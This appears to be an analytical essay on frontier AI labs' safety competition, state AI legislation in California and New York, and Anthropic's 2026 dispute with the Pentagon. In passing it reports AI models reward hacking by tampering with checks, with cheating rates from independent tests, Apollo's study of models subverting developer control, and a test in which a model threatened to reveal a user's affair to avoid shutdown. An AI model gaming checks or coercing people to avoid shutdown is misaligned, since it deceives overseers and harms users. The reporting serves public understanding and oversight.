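Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on 15 October, went much further. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the agreement gives six METR staff company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. The closest equivalent at OpenAI is its agreement with Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers.

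| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Four agreed claims about whether models subvert their developers' control, for specific models and periods |
| Contact with staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo may suggest others |
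| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | Information that is technically infeasible to share, a security risk or protected intellectual property |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic may redact narrow, predefined categories | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
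| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

The difference in contact with staff may matter most, because an evaluator who can talk freely with employees may learn about problems that nobody thought to put in the agreement. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to disclose that OpenAI declined.

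OpenAI's three other agreements are narrower. METR will look for misbehaviour in one very large training run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment. Goodfire, which specializes in interpretability, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz welcomed all four agreements but observed that none would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

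Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

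Anthropic's more generous terms also have limits. METR is the only evaluator with those terms, and according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, organizations on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need its permission to publish. When METR reported in November on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk were missing, although readers did learn that METR considered them important. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regretted in particular that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration.

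OpenAI's terms improved between the summer and November. In the summer pilot, its evaluators could not independently disclose redactions, but under the November terms Apollo can discuss how redactions affect its findings. Anthropic had granted METR a similar right a month before, which is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's example affected the terms OpenAI offered. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI's announcement linked the work to its commitments under the White House accord. Those government-backed commitments may have done as much as Anthropic to bring about the agreements.

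### Whether copying makes models safer

A framework or an evaluator is useful only if it changes the models or how companies use them. One way to look for a change is to compare how models behave. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it scores well on a task without doing it, for example by tampering with the check meant to verify its work.

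TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives far higher rates for xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%).

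OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is consistent with a race to the top, since the company that started the race should sometimes fall behind if rivals respond to one another's progress. But OpenAI had its own reasons to work on cheating after the Hugging Face attack. The attack grew out of agents trying to cheat on a test, and customers dislike a model that only pretends to finish a job. Imitation could explain the result, but so could embarrassment over the attack and customer complaints.

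A reader could not have predicted these cheating rates from knowing which companies had a framework. Google DeepMind published one in May 2024 and xAI finished one in 2025, yet each had a model that cheated in at least half of its runs. Most frameworks concentrate on catastrophic dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so they may not be designed to prevent everyday cheating.

Rankings also change with the test. On Gray Swan's test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, two Gemini 4 models did best and Anthropic's came close behind. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested 13 models from four developers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest cheating rate (0%) and a DeepSeek model had the highest (13.9%). In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own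 models but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with terrorist attacks and bioweapons, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*.

Published comparisons like these could make imitation work better by showing recruits and customers how models behave as well as what companies promise. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes that the tracker will start a "race to the top". The Future of Life Institute likewise intends its index to put reputational pressure on companies, and neither organization needs its own frontier model to publish such comparisons.

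Competition can also lead companies to abandon good practices they already share. Obsolete's *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control* argued in September 2026 that AI companies had largely kept to an unwritten rule against training methods that make models more capable but harder to understand. Citing The Information, it reported that OpenAI had broken the rule with its Astra model, and suggested that this was connected to OpenAI falling behind Anthropic. If so, Anthropic's lead pushed OpenAI towards a dangerous shortcut. Using such a method would also make GPT-6.2 Astra's low cheating rate somewhat less reassuring, since researchers have more trouble ruling out hidden misbehaviour in a model they understand less well.

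### The developers that imitation misses

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, accepts that competition can improve safety in some ways. If customers complain that a model is untrustworthy, its developer has a reason to fix it, and once one company finds a fix, its competitors need one too. But he objects that neither this pressure nor another company's example guarantees that every relevant developer will adopt safe enough practices. He calls getting them all to do so the adoption problem. He cites the 17 months between Anthropic's framework and Meta's. In that time, Meta released its Llama 3 models, whose weights anyone could download.

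The worst developer matters a great deal if one company's mistake could cause a catastrophe. As an invented example, suppose four careful companies each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a careless fifth has a 10% chance, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (0.99⁴ × 0.9), or about 13.5%. If the four careful companies halve their risks by copying one another's best practices, the total falls to 11.8%. If only the careless company halves its risk, the total falls to 8.7%. Imitation tends to produce the smaller improvement, because the companies most likely to follow a good example are those that already care about their reputation for safety.

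Anthropic replies that it doesn't rely on imitation alone. Amodei's November essay proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and pacing. Adler acknowledges that, as far as he knows, Anthropic has never said a race to the top would be sufficient. But he thinks the phrase gives that impression and should always come with a call for what he calls "lifting up the floor".

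This reply answers the objection only if the laws pass and influence the companies that example alone does not. The EU's AI Act already places duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a safety framework. Yet Mistral, the leading European developer, came last of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index and had published no framework. Because the code requires companies to show their frameworks only to regulators, outsiders cannot tell from the lack of a published one whether the law has changed what Mistral does.

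## How company practice became state law

A law can bind developers that would not adopt a safety practice voluntarily, and a company that already follows the practice can make the law easier to pass. The company shows that compliance is possible, and it can suggest wording and explain which requirements would work. It loses little when the law takes effect, because most of the new costs fall on rivals that had not adopted the practice.

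California debated a law of this kind in 2024. The bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety protocols. That July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee that it had applied its RSP to two major launches and found it a reasonable burden for any company able to spend $100 million on training a model. It added that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, a much smaller company, had similar policies. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, made a similar point in his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, saying that it "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made".

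### Earlier companies that backed regulation

In his 1995 book *Trading Up*, the political scientist David Vogel used the term "California effect" for the spread of strict rules from a large, rich market to other places. California limited car exhaust more tightly than the rest of the United States. Carmakers wanted to sell there, so they built cleaner cars, and after paying for the engineering they had less reason to oppose similar limits elsewhere. German manufacturers, for example, already fitted catalytic converters for American buyers, so they had less to fear from strict European limits in the 1980s than French and Italian makers of small cars.

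In Vogel's account of the California effect, a government acts first and companies adapt. Anthropic wrote its RSP before any law required one, so the account better explains how a law spreads from state to state than where the first law comes from.

The chemical company DuPont is a closer match, because it backed limits before they existed. DuPont was the largest producer of CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. It resisted regulation for years and cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new American rules looked unlikely. In 1986 it resumed the research and supported international limits, a year before governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. Yet in early March 1988 its chief executive told senators that the science did not justify steep cuts. Later that month a scientific panel reported worse ozone losses than expected, and DuPont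 promised to stop making CFCs.

Scholars disagree about how much of this was self-interest. A phase-out would create a market for more expensive substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to supply. But scientists had also reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and the United States was threatening to regulate alone.

DuPont's size did matter, because it could tell governments from its own laboratory work how soon substitutes would be ready, which few others could have done credibly. This partly supports the idea that a leading company has special influence. The comparison with Anthropic is weak commercially, though. California's AI bills did not force anyone to switch from a rival's model to Claude, and they mostly required large rivals to produce documents that several of them already published. Anthropic therefore had less to gain than DuPont, and the rules it backed changed less. DuPont's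 history also shows that a company may start to support regulation once regulation looks likely, in which case its support is partly a result of the political change it seems to have caused.

### SB 1047 and Anthropic's amendments

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down. The developer also had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure, and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Fines could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for later violations.

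Anthropic did not support the bill as it stood in July 2024, but promised to do so if legislators made all the changes it wanted. It preferred an approach it called deterrence, in which companies would choose the content of their own protocols and the state would mostly wait for a catastrophe before asking whether a bad protocol had contributed to it. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew the best practices. Its leaders had spent months on the RSP, and applying it to a product for the first time still exposed many ambiguities.

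The main objection to penalizing companies only after a catastrophe is that the penalty comes too late, and a bankrupt company cannot pay for the damage. Reckless driving, by comparison, is illegal even if no one crashes. Anthropic answered that the state might enforce the wrong precautions. That is a reasonable worry about detailed rules, but a poor reason to oppose checks on whether a company follows its own protocol, and Anthropic did accept some enforcement of that.

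The offer of support gave Anthropic leverage, because Wiener would lose the backing of a frontier developer if he refused the changes. On 15 August he amended the bill and said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). The table compares Anthropic's requests with the bill the legislature passed and with SB 53, the law California adopted a year later.

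| Provision | Anthropic's request, July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed, August 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines before harm occurs | Only for failing to write, publish or follow a protocol, lying about it, or creating an imminent catastrophic risk | Mainly for imminent threats to public safety; courts could order a developer to stop other violations | Up to $1 million per violation of the disclosure duties |
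| Liability after a catastrophe | Courts weigh the quality of the developer's protocol | Granted | No such provision |
| Regulator | No new agency | No new agency, but a nine-member board and an existing agency with power to write rules | Existing agencies receive reports |
| Outside audits | Not among its requests | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
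| Whistleblowers | Direct employees only | Employees, contractors and some advisers | Employees who work on critical safety risks |
| Checks on cloud customers | None | Kept | None |

Other companies also wanted many of the August amendments. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin, then a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors and later a critic of Amodei, credited talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. The removal of a penalty for perjury or of rules on uniform pricing is therefore weak evidence of Anthropic's influence in particular.

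The liability clause is better evidence of Anthropic's influence. Anthropic had called shared liability the core of its proposal, and had asked that courts consider the quality of a company's protocol when judging whether the company had taken reasonable care. Three weeks later, the bill contained a clause to that effect. The request was specific, and opponents who only wanted a weaker bill had no obvious reason to make it.

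Anthropic failed to remove the checks on cloud customers, lengthen the reporting deadline or do much to narrow the whistleblower protections. In its second letter, on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the new bill as halfway between the original and the version it had proposed. It told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but it said it was not certain and did not formally endorse the bill. Wiener had given up much of the state's power to act before harm occurred and got this qualified approval in return.

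That approval still had some value, because opponents were predicting serious damage to the industry and a company the bill would regulate was now calling the burden feasible. But the amendments did not persuade the main opponents. OpenAI wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose the bill. Eight California Democrats in Congress had already urged a veto, and the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote after the amendments that substantial problems remained. Russell Wald of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI told the Los Angeles Times that the changes might appease a couple of leading companies but did little for academics and open-source developers.

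The bill passed the Senate 29–9, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public false confidence, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. Anthropic had told him in its second letter that the focus on large developers was a good feature, but its advice did not persuade him on this point.

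### SB 53 and the governor's own report

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for what became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The final version came out in June 2025, and Wiener used it as the basis for SB 53. The bill kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and put its main duties on companies with large revenues. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, so his objection to rules based on size cannot have been as firm as it looked. The new bill differed from the vetoed one in requiring much less of developers and drawing on his own experts' report.

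Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called this a "very light-touch approach", because the state does not set the standards for frameworks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* points out that the duties also apply mostly when a company releases a model, whereas SB 1047 would have imposed several before training began.

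SB 53 is clearly connected to existing company practice. Encode AI, one of the bill's three sponsors, said the bill built on the experts' report and codified the voluntary commitments of major tech companies. When the experts published their draft, Anthropic noted that many of the recommendations matched what it and other frontier companies already did. A month after the final report, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed a law very similar to SB 53. Since the report came first, the resemblance does not show that Anthropic supplied the bill's wording.

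Legislators weakened the bill in its last weeks. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had added annual outside audits, starting in 2030 so that enough auditors would exist by then. On 5 September legislators removed the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million. The attorney general lost the power to change which developers the law covers, and companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally.

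Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which now cover only employees whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety risks. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025) criticized these late changes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the amendments. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that it was the first large AI company to do so. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further, and two other business groups opposed it outright. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argued that OpenAI's complaints about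 stifling innovation looked weaker once the bill no longer required audits. OpenAI had asked Newsom in August to let companies satisfy state rules through federal or European commitments. It never endorsed the bill, but the final law gave it part of what it wanted by allowing the state to designate federal rules that developers can follow instead of some of California's.

Anthropic endorsed the bill too late to have shaped most of its text. If the endorsement mattered, it reassured legislators before the final votes or made it easier for Newsom to sign. He might well have signed without it, since the bill's requirements were light, it was based on a report he had commissioned, and it already had the support of labour groups, campaigners and AI safety organizations.

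### Whether Anthropic wanted a stronger law

Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 and, according to thezvi, that the company was "not the limiting factor" in the law's final strength. The second claim fits the record well, since the Assembly committee explained the late cuts as a response to opponents and listed Anthropic among the supporters.

The first part is harder to judge. In July 2025, Anthropic proposed a revenue threshold of around $100 million, much stricter than the one in the final law. Its endorsement (Anthropic, 2025) asked for more detail about companies' tests and for regulators to have the power to update the rules, days after legislators had taken such a power from the attorney general. But it did not ask legislators to restore the audits, and its July proposal had not included any. In June, Amodei had written in the New York Times that state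 laws should be narrow and focus on transparency. If Anthropic fought for the audits, it did so in private and against its chief executive's public advice. Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, a change Anthropic had requested for SB 1047.

The sponsors' public statements are inconclusive. Encode credited the experts' report and the industry's commitments, without singling out one lab. Calvin, a senior lawyer at Encode when it sponsored SB 53, did not include the bill in his list of complaints about Anthropic. That is slight evidence in Amodei's favour, since Calvin would have had reason to mention any attempt to weaken the bill, although his list was mostly about the following year.

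In its second letter on SB 1047, in 2024, Anthropic named three essentials for a good law: transparency, incentives to make safety plans effective, and little collateral damage. It warned that with transparency alone, companies could publish very weak plans and face only public disapproval. SB 53 adds fines, but they are capped at $1 million, a trivial sum for a company with revenue in the billions, and they punish a company for breaking its framework, not for writing a weak one. By its own 2024 standard, then, Anthropic endorsed a law that lacked most of the second essential. The law was probably better than none, but it achieved less than Anthropic had once thought necessary.

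Anthropic had argued that a legal duty would stop companies from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful. California's SB 53 requires companies to keep publishing a framework but lets them decide how demanding it should be. A company can change the contents if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate "frontier compliance framework", which was weaker than its RSP and contained no binding provisions on models used internally. Amodei defended this as necessary for flexibility.

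### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who then led its policy work, publicly criticized the bill. He thought some definitions were too broad and that a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would produce needless reports. He also wrote that the state could impose multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations, which he called "a real risk to smaller companies".

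Alex Bores, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, called parts of this misleading. He replied that the $100 million threshold excluded small companies, that courts reserve maximum fines for severe violations, and that New York's financial firms already report cyber incidents within 72 hours.

Bores had the stronger argument about small companies. Anthropic had told California a year earlier that a similar $100 million threshold largely exempted smaller players and that companies above it could bear the burden. Clark may have been thinking of the smallest companies above the threshold, but readers would naturally have thought he meant start-ups. His complaint about the deadline did match Anthropic's earlier position, and people can reasonably disagree about it.

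Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The final law kept the 72-hour deadline and created a state office to oversee developers. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the result.

Clark had wanted lower fines, but technology companies and investors had lobbied hard for a weaker bill, and Hochul had her own reasons to avoid a clash with the industry. Clark's criticism may have helped the companies and investors by showing that even the most safety-minded lab had objections. New York is also an odd example of the California effect. Vogel described strict rules leading other places to strengthen weaker ones, whereas California's milder law gave New York a reason to weaken a stricter bill. Once a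 company has helped make a modest standard workable in one state, legislators elsewhere may treat that standard as the most they can reasonably ask for.

### The defeat of the 2025 moratorium

All these state laws depended on Congress leaving states free to act. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Amodei opposed the plan in a New York Times essay on 5 June, described in CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, and asked Congress to set transparency rules instead. He began with a test in which Anthropic's newest model threatened to reveal a user's affair to avoid being shut down. Being a developer gave him this vivid example, but he did not need the best model to get it. Later that month Anthropic reported similar behaviour in tests of other companies' models.

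The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The most direct cause was that Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, abandoned a five-year compromise she had reached with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's chief advocate in the Senate. She feared it would not protect children and musicians. Tennessee had recently passed a law against AI imitations of singers' voices. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, child-safety groups and populist conservatives also opposed the moratorium. Many senators joined the majority only after the plan had clearly failed, so the result was less secure beforehand than the margin suggests.

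Anthropic was unusual among large AI companies in openly opposing the moratorium, which took some courage when the White House supported it. But the people who turned the vote did not need Anthropic to persuade them that states should keep their powers, and the moratorium would very probably have failed without Amodei's essay. Anthropic also supported some federal limits on the states. Its own 2026 draft bill, which thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, would have overridden some state laws.

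### Whether the company had to be at the frontier

Anthropic's models were among the best in the world in both 2024 and 2025, but Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the other. The quality of Anthropic's models cannot explain that difference. The second bill differed from the first, the governor was involved in drafting it, and the firmness of Anthropic's support had changed.

Standing as a frontier developer could still have been necessary for influence, even if it was not sufficient. Legislators want to hear from companies that a law would regulate, because a company outside its scope gives up nothing by praising it. The Assembly committee listed Anthropic among SB 53's supporters as "a frontier model developer", which suggests that this status carried some weight. However, SB 53 defines frontier developers by how much computing power they have used, and its main duties apply to those with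 enough revenue. A lab six months behind the leader could easily meet both thresholds. Magic's policy shows that even a small company could write a safety framework, though such a company could not show what running a huge business under one would be like.

Support was scarce because most of the companies qualified to give it did not want to. Google, Meta and OpenAI all had the size and expertise to give SB 53 a credible endorsement before it passed, but none did. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was then behind the leaders, backed the earlier bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. Newsom vetoed that bill despite Musk's support and Anthropic's more cautious approval. On this evidence, a credible near-frontier lab with Anthropic's views would probably have influenced state law about as much as Anthropic did.

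The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes a proposal in the Massachusetts Senate that would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. Anthropic, which by then wanted laws to require outside evaluators, supported the proposal, while Google and OpenAI, two of its strongest competitors, opposed it. Hiring evaluators would also cost developers more than publishing a framework does. For these reasons, the bill's passage would be better evidence of Anthropic's influence than SB 53, especially if wavering legislators said that Anthropic's support had changed their votes.

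## Bargaining with the Pentagon over limits on military use

A frontier lab should have more leverage over an agency that relies on its models than over a legislator who can ignore its advice. The most direct test of this so far is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) over two uses of Claude that the company would not allow.

### How a bargain divides the gains

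Economists often model negotiations with a rule that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Each side has an outside payoff, meaning what it would get if the talks failed. If a deal would create more than the two outside payoffs combined, the rule gives each side its outside payoff plus half of the remaining gain. For a lab selling to a government buyer:

lab's payoff = lab's outside payoff + ½ × (total − lab's outside payoff − buyer's outside payoff)

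Suppose a deal is worth 100 in total. Without it, the lab can make 20 from other customers and the buyer can get 60 from an older model. If they split the remaining 20 equally, the lab gets 20 + 10 = 30 and the buyer gets 60 + 10 = 70. The table, also with invented numbers, adds a rival that offers a good substitute and a buyer that can also punish the lab for refusing.

| Situation | Lab's outside payoff | Buyer's outside payoff | Remaining gain | Lab gets | Buyer gets |
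|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only an older model as an alternative | 20 | 60 | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| A rival offers a good substitute | 20 | 75 | 5 | 22.5 | 77.5 |
| A rival offers a substitute and the buyer can punish refusal | 0 | 75 | 25 | 12.5 | 87.5 |

The lab loses 7.5 when the buyer has a substitute, even though the lab's own model is as good as before. It loses another 10 when the buyer can also punish it, even if the buyer never does, because the lab now has more to lose if the talks fail.

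Having the best model helps a lab bargain because the buyer's alternatives are worse. Under Nash's rule, the lab gains half a point for every point by which the buyer's outside payoff falls. A small lead therefore gains the lab little, and a second frontier lab that is willing to sell can remove most of the benefit of a large lead.

The example assumes that the buyer loses nothing by punishing the lab. If lawsuits and disrupted work reduced the buyer's payoff from doing so by 10, its outside payoff would be 65 and the lab would get 17.5. If the courts were certain to block the punishment, the lab would again get 22.5.

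### Two limits and a deadline

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Amodei (2026) says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. Judge Rita Lin recounts much of the later history, mostly from undisputed facts, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Officials vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret work. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, and in July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

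The Pentagon's terms were looser than those for ordinary customers. The military could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets with no human involved. Both limits were promises in a contract, and once Anthropic had delivered the model, it could not see how the military used it or stop a forbidden use.

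The Pentagon worked under these limits for months, but this may not show that Anthropic had leverage. The Pentagon may have had no plans for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, in which case it gave up little by accepting the limits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in either, even at the height of the dispute.

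In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. This made it harder for the Pentagon to give way, because an exception for Anthropic would now have broken a department-wide policy. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, thezvi calls the wording highly unusual and says Anthropic was happy to continue under its existing contract.

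Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He argued that the law on surveillance is out of date. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would therefore still allow the surveillance Anthropic feared. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mostly because he considered current models too unreliable. He thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and he said the Pentagon had turned down an offer of joint research to make the models more reliable.

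Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth said Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but added that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which would hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, which would let agencies exclude it from defence systems and contracts. Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry to meet defence needs, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei objected that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential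 to it. The threats do conflict as descriptions of Claude, but they were compatible as bargaining tactics because both gave Anthropic more reason to agree.

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic found "virtually no progress" on either limit in the Pentagon's last contract wording. Amodei rejected the wording on 26 February and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence.

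Under Nash's rule, two sides reach a deal whenever both could gain from one, so the rule alone does not explain this breakdown. It assumes the parties can divide the gains as if they were money. A different price would not have helped if the Pentagon preferred a rival's model without limits over Claude with them, and Anthropic would rather lose the customer than sell Claude without limits. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had started the company.

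### The deal OpenAI signed the same day

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February to supply models for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces parts of the contract. The company listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two closely match Anthropic's limits, but the two companies used very different means to protect them.

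| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Almost any military use, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes", subject to applicable law, operational requirements and safety protocols |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even where the law allows it | At first, no "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, as judged by existing law; from 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
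| Autonomous weapons | None that are fully autonomous while models remain unreliable | No independent control of weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires a human |
| Intelligence agencies | Foreign intelligence work allowed | No use by Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) without a new agreement |
| Control after delivery | No access to the deployed model | Cloud only; OpenAI runs its own safety filters, and its security-cleared staff take part |

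The weapons clause gives the Pentagon considerable freedom. If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control in some situation, the clause might no longer forbid the use of OpenAI's models there. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. The extract cites one Pentagon directive dated January 2023, but the wording on human control includes no date. OpenAI relies more on cloud deployment, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself. That is a real obstacle for now, though a weapon with a dependable data link might not need an on-device model.

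The first version relied on existing law to limit surveillance, which was the weakness Amodei had complained about. The amendment of 2 March added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans through "commercially acquired" personal information, an example Amodei had given four days earlier. The clause still applies only to intentional surveillance, and OpenAI's wording ties it to "applicable laws".

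The amendment is decent evidence that Anthropic's refusal had some effect, because a promise about purchased data is unusually specific and the Pentagon gave it to a supplier that had already signed. But other people were pressing for such limits too, including more than 100 Google workers who, Fortune reports, had asked their company for similar ones that week. In a memo to his staff, which reached the press and later the court record, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's original arrangement "safety theater".

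OpenAI says it told the government that Anthropic should not receive the designation and asked the Pentagon to offer all labs the same terms. But its deal weakened Anthropic's position. OpenAI shared Anthropic's aims but did not insist on the same terms, so in February 2026 the Pentagon had a frontier supplier that accepted "all lawful purposes". If every frontier lab had insisted on Anthropic's two limits, Hegseth could not have said that he had other vendors. A lab's leverage over a buyer therefore depends partly on whether its rivals have already copied its standards.

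### Two laws and two courts

On 3 March Hegseth signed formal decisions under two procurement laws. Congress wrote the first, Section 3252, after senators became concerned in 2010 about counterfeit or malicious components in military systems. The second, Section 4713, is part of a 2018 act that covers federal agencies generally. Challenges under Section 4713 go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue there as well as in California. It filed both cases on 9 March.

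In California, Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's order to contractors and the Section 3252 designation. She did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 exclusion while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against court interference in military procurement during an active conflict.

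The final rulings also favoured different sides. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims and granted a permanent injunction. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
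| Is a hostile motive necessary? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
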